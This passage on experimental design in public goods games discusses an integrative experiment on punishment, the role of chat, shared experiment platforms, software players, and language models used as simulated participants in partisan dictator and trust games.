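All these experiments changed one or two features and held the rest constant. This approach can show that a feature matters, but not how much it matters compared with other features or whether its effect depends on them. For example, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), more than 2,500 papers have studied the role of punishment in sustaining cooperation, and researchers still disagree about when it helps.

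Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features at once, with 7,100 participants and 360 versions of the game:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| Marginal per capita return | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Chat | On or off |
| Size of contributions | Any amount, or all or nothing |
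| Where each player's money starts | Own account or common fund |
| Others' earnings | Visible or hidden |
| Who punished or rewarded whom | Visible or hidden |
| Number of rounds left | Known or unknown |
| Punishment | On or off |
| Cost of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Loss to the target per coin spent on punishment | 1 to 4 coins |
| Reward | On or off |
| Gain to the target per coin spent on reward | 0.5 to 1.5 coins |

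The experimenters paired each version that allowed punishment with one that was otherwise identical but did not. They collected the data in two waves:

1. In the first wave, they spread 320 versions as evenly as possible over the possible combinations and ran each of them once. This gave them a wide range of games but an imprecise result for each.
2. In the second wave, they randomly chose 20 new combinations and ran each with and without punishment, aiming for 12 groups per version. After exclusions, 8 to 12 groups remained in each.

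The table shows the averages:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Efficiency measures how much of the possible gain from cooperation a group actually earned:

efficiency = (group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

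Punishment raised contributions but left groups poorer, although the fall in efficiency in the second wave narrowly missed statistical significance. For example, in the four-person game where each player has 20 tokens and contributions are multiplied by 1.6, a rise in contributions from 73% to 80% adds 5.6 tokens to the fund and gives the group a net gain of 3.4. But when one player pays a token to reduce another's earnings by three, the group loses 4, so one such punishment per round is enough to cancel the gain.

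Groups in this experiment also had little room to raise their contributions, since they already contributed nearly three quarters of their money without punishment. The strangers in Fehr and Gächter's first punishment experiment had contributed less than a fifth.

The averages hide large differences between games. Alsobay and colleagues sorted similar versions from the first wave into 20 clusters to get usable estimates. Punishment cut efficiency by 44% in one cluster, from 0.78 to 0.44, and raised it by 43% in another, from 0.56 to 0.80. Estimates from the second wave are more reliable because many groups played each version, and they ranged from a 44% loss of efficiency to a 29% gain. Even these extremes are probably exaggerated, because only about a third of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between games. The rest was chance, which tends to push the highest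 and lowest estimates further apart.

### Predicting the result of a new game

If the differences between games follow a pattern, that pattern should make it possible to predict the result of a game nobody has played. Alsobay and colleagues trained five statistical models on the first wave and tested them on the 20 new combinations. The models used each game's features and the group earnings without punishment to predict the earnings with punishment. Fifty-three academics and 500 laypeople also predicted the earnings with punishment.

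The researchers scored predictions by R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of the squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of the squared errors from always guessing the first-wave average)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. The best model scored 0.53, while the academics' average prediction scored 0.02 and the laypeople's 0.05. No individual beat the model, although the best layperson came very close.

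The comparison is uncertain because it covers only 20 games, and the 95% interval for the model's lead over the academics just includes zero. Most of the academics weren't specialists, since only six of them came from the group of invited researchers who had written public goods papers.

The figure of 0.53 also comes from the model that performed best on the new games. A researcher choosing a model beforehand would probably have picked the neural network, which had the smallest error when tested within the first wave. Its error in the second wave implies an R-squared of about 0.23. This is still well above what people achieved, so the effect of punishment seems to depend on the game in a way that researchers can learn.

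### Why communication matters most

To find out which features the best model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time across the new games and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling chat raised the error by 60%. Shuffling the next most important feature, whether money started in the player's own account or in the common fund, raised it by 18%, and shuffling the number of rounds raised it by 11.5%. Chat was also the most important feature in the other four models.

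Punishment did more good when groups could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players can use chat to agree on what they expect of one another and to avoid punishing the same person too much. This fits the commons experiments, where fines did harm when players couldn't talk and seemed to help when they could. One group of 15 used chat to agree to spend all their coins rewarding one another in every round, in a game where a reward was worth more than it cost. The group's efficiency score was 27, compared with 1 for full cooperation, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

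Some features helped only in combination. In the model, punishment worked better in longer games only if players could chat. Starting the money in the common fund made punishment more effective when players could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to leave or take all of it. Knowing how much a target lost per coin spent on punishment barely improved the predictions, although experimenters have given it a lot of attention.

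The evidence is weaker for these combinations than for chat. The model selected them from dozens of possible combinations using 150 complete pairs of games from the first wave, each played once. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

All the participants came from the online platforms Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and those from Prolific lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. They received 20 coins per round, worth about 7 cents. The experiment can't show whether chat would matter as much in Muscat or Athens, where students often punished high contributors, or with a week's wages at stake. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that there is "a large gap" between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run this kind of experiment in the setting they care about.

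### Designing a single experiment

Few researchers can recruit 7,100 people, but others can use these results to plan smaller experiments. Experimenters often turn chat off to keep a game simple, but in a study of punishment this creates the conditions in which punishment is most likely to do harm. Experimenters should report details that seem trivial, including the game's name and where the money starts, so that others can tell whether two experiments tested the same thing.

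It costs little to vary a second feature. Suppose a researcher can afford 80 groups and wants to test punishment. The obvious plan is to let 40 groups punish and run the other 40 without punishment, with chat off throughout. The researcher could instead turn chat on for half of the groups in each set:

| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| **No punishment** | 20 groups | 20 groups |
| **Punishment** | 20 groups | 20 groups |

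There are still 40 groups with punishment and 40 without, so the researcher can estimate the average effect of punishment about as precisely as before. The new plan also shows how punishment works with and without chat. But the margin of error for the difference between those two effects is twice as large as for the average effect, so measuring that difference equally well would take four times as many groups.

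A researcher who wants to make a general claim about punishment could give each pair of groups a different game. The average result would then apply to a range of games, but the researcher would learn very little about any particular game because each would be run only once. Someone advising a fishery instead needs many groups to play one game that resembles the fishery.

### Shared platforms

Results are easier to combine when researchers use the same software. Alsobay and colleagues ran their games on Empirica, an open-source platform for online experiments in which groups interact live. It let them run hundreds of versions with the same screens and instructions, so differences in their results couldn't come from differences between laboratories. They also published their data and code, so other researchers can add a fifteenth feature or recruit a different population.

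*The Morality Game* (Stanley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where researchers can choose the settings for an experiment and launch it with a click, without programming. The platform pays participants and stores the results in a common format. Other researchers can press a "replicate" button to copy every setting of an earlier study.

Every experiment on the platform is a series of game trees, diagrams in which each choice leads to further choices or to payoffs. While their partner chooses, players privately predict the choice. These predictions are valuable because resolving several disputes about games requires knowing whether people acted on their expectations or their preferences, and many experimenters never ask what players expected.

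The common format limits what researchers can study. oTree, a widely used programming tool for economic experiments, allows almost any design, including auctions and games in continuous time, but Stanley and colleagues argue that this freedom makes results hard to compare. Their own platform doesn't yet let players communicate or show emotions, although they plan to add both. Researchers therefore can't yet use it to study communication, the feature that mattered most in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment.

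Studies that share a platform also share its quirks. The Morality Game's instructions tell participants that they are making moral decisions. If calling a game "Community" can raise cooperation, calling it "Morality" may do so too, and Levitt and List would expect the instructions to increase the moral pressure. Comparisons between two studies on the platform might still be valid, because the pressure is the same in both, but the overall level of cooperation would be harder to trust. Researchers could test the effect by running the same game trees under a neutral name.

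### Software players

A software player lets the experimenter control exactly what a participant's partner does. For example, the software can defect against everyone in round three, and the experimenter can see who forgives it. With human partners, only some participants would meet an early defection, partly because of how they themselves had played. Participants can't help a computer by being generous, so Houser and Kurzban could use software players to measure confusion.

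Software players are poor substitutes for people when a researcher wants to measure trust or kindness. Software that follows a fixed rule also can't take part in the bargaining and persuasion that shape a group.

Researchers can also test a game's design using only software players before paying people to take part. On the Morality Game, they can set how selfish, envious or cautious each software player is and how many steps ahead it plans. These trials can show that a game is too long or that two theories predict the same result, but not how people will play, because the researchers set the software players' behavior in advance.

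### Language models as simulated participants

Language models might avoid that problem because nobody has to program their choices. They learn to continue a text from huge amounts of human writing. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) used them in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* to repeat four American experiments on political loyalty. In the original experiments, Democrats and Republicans playing dictator and trust games gave or sent more money to supporters of their own party than to supporters of the other.

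The researchers used base models, which have not had the further training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. Each simulated participant was created and tested in these steps:

1. The model answered interview questions about a person's life, which produced a long backstory.
2. The researchers matched backstories to the real participants by characteristics such as age and political party.
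3. They told the model what year it was and gave it the instructions that the real participants had read.
4. They filtered out answers that did not fit the character.

The table shows how much more participants gave or sent to their own side, averaged over both parties, with one of the three models the researchers tested:

| Experiment | People | Simulated, full method | Simulated, without the year or the filter |
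|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 2.38 | 1.14 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.75 | 1.12 |

The full method reproduced these gaps well but was less accurate on the amounts given. In the 2014 dictator game, real Republicans gave 3.21 to other Republicans and 2.56 to Democrats, while simulated Republicans gave 3.95 and 3.38, so the simulation overstated their generosity.

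The close match in the gaps also depended on the method. Without the year and the filter, the model missed almost the whole gap in the 2015 trust game. Researchers can tell which method works best only if they already have the human results, which they don't for an experiment nobody has run. All four human studies were published before the models came out, so the models may have been trained on text that described the findings. A stricter test would be to publish the simulated results before recruiting the human participants.

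Ordinary chatbots may be worse at this. Moon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ang Li and others, which found that characters written by assistant models rarely had hardships or social difficulties. Simulations that used those characters almost never matched studies of real people. Moon and colleagues blame the training that makes assistants helpful and positive. Unusually pleasant characters would probably cooperate too much in a social dilemma.

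Simulations may be more useful for suggesting experiments than for replacing them. The gap in the dictator game was much larger in 2019 than in 2014, and the researchers who ran the 2019 study thought that Americans had become more partisan. But the two studies also used different instructions, and the 2019 instructions ended with a reminder, in bold type, of the other person's party. Moon and colleagues simulated every combination of year, instructions and type of participant. Changing the instructions widened the gap by 1.18, while changing the year widened it by only 0.40. Researchers can test whether the instructions explain the larger gap by randomly giving real people one set or the other in the same week.

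### Matching the design to the question

Whether a game should include a feature such as chat between players depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know whether people care about strangers should leave chat out, because players who have made a promise may cooperate only to keep it. But chat should be included in a study of how a village could manage its pasture, because the villagers will certainly talk to each other.

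| Question | Informative design | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Do people care what strangers receive? | One-shot play for money that matters to them, with a comparison group playing with computers | Names and instructions that hint at the right answer |
| Do they cooperate because they expect others to? | Paid predictions, and a version in which one player moves second | Inferring expectations from the choice itself |
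| Does a rule help groups? | Random assignment of the rule in several versions of the game, with earnings as the main result | Counting contributions without the cost of the rule |
| What will people do in a particular place? | Payoffs, relationships and talk that resemble those in that place | Assuming that the size of the effect will hold elsewhere |
| How does a group reach agreement? | Repeated play with chat and a record of each step | Software players that can't negotiate |

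Some goals conflict, such as giving participants practice and having them play only once. A researcher can let them practise with computers and then play once with a stranger, although they may carry habits from the practice into the real game. The researcher can measure the effect of the practice by randomly assigning half of the participants to skip it.
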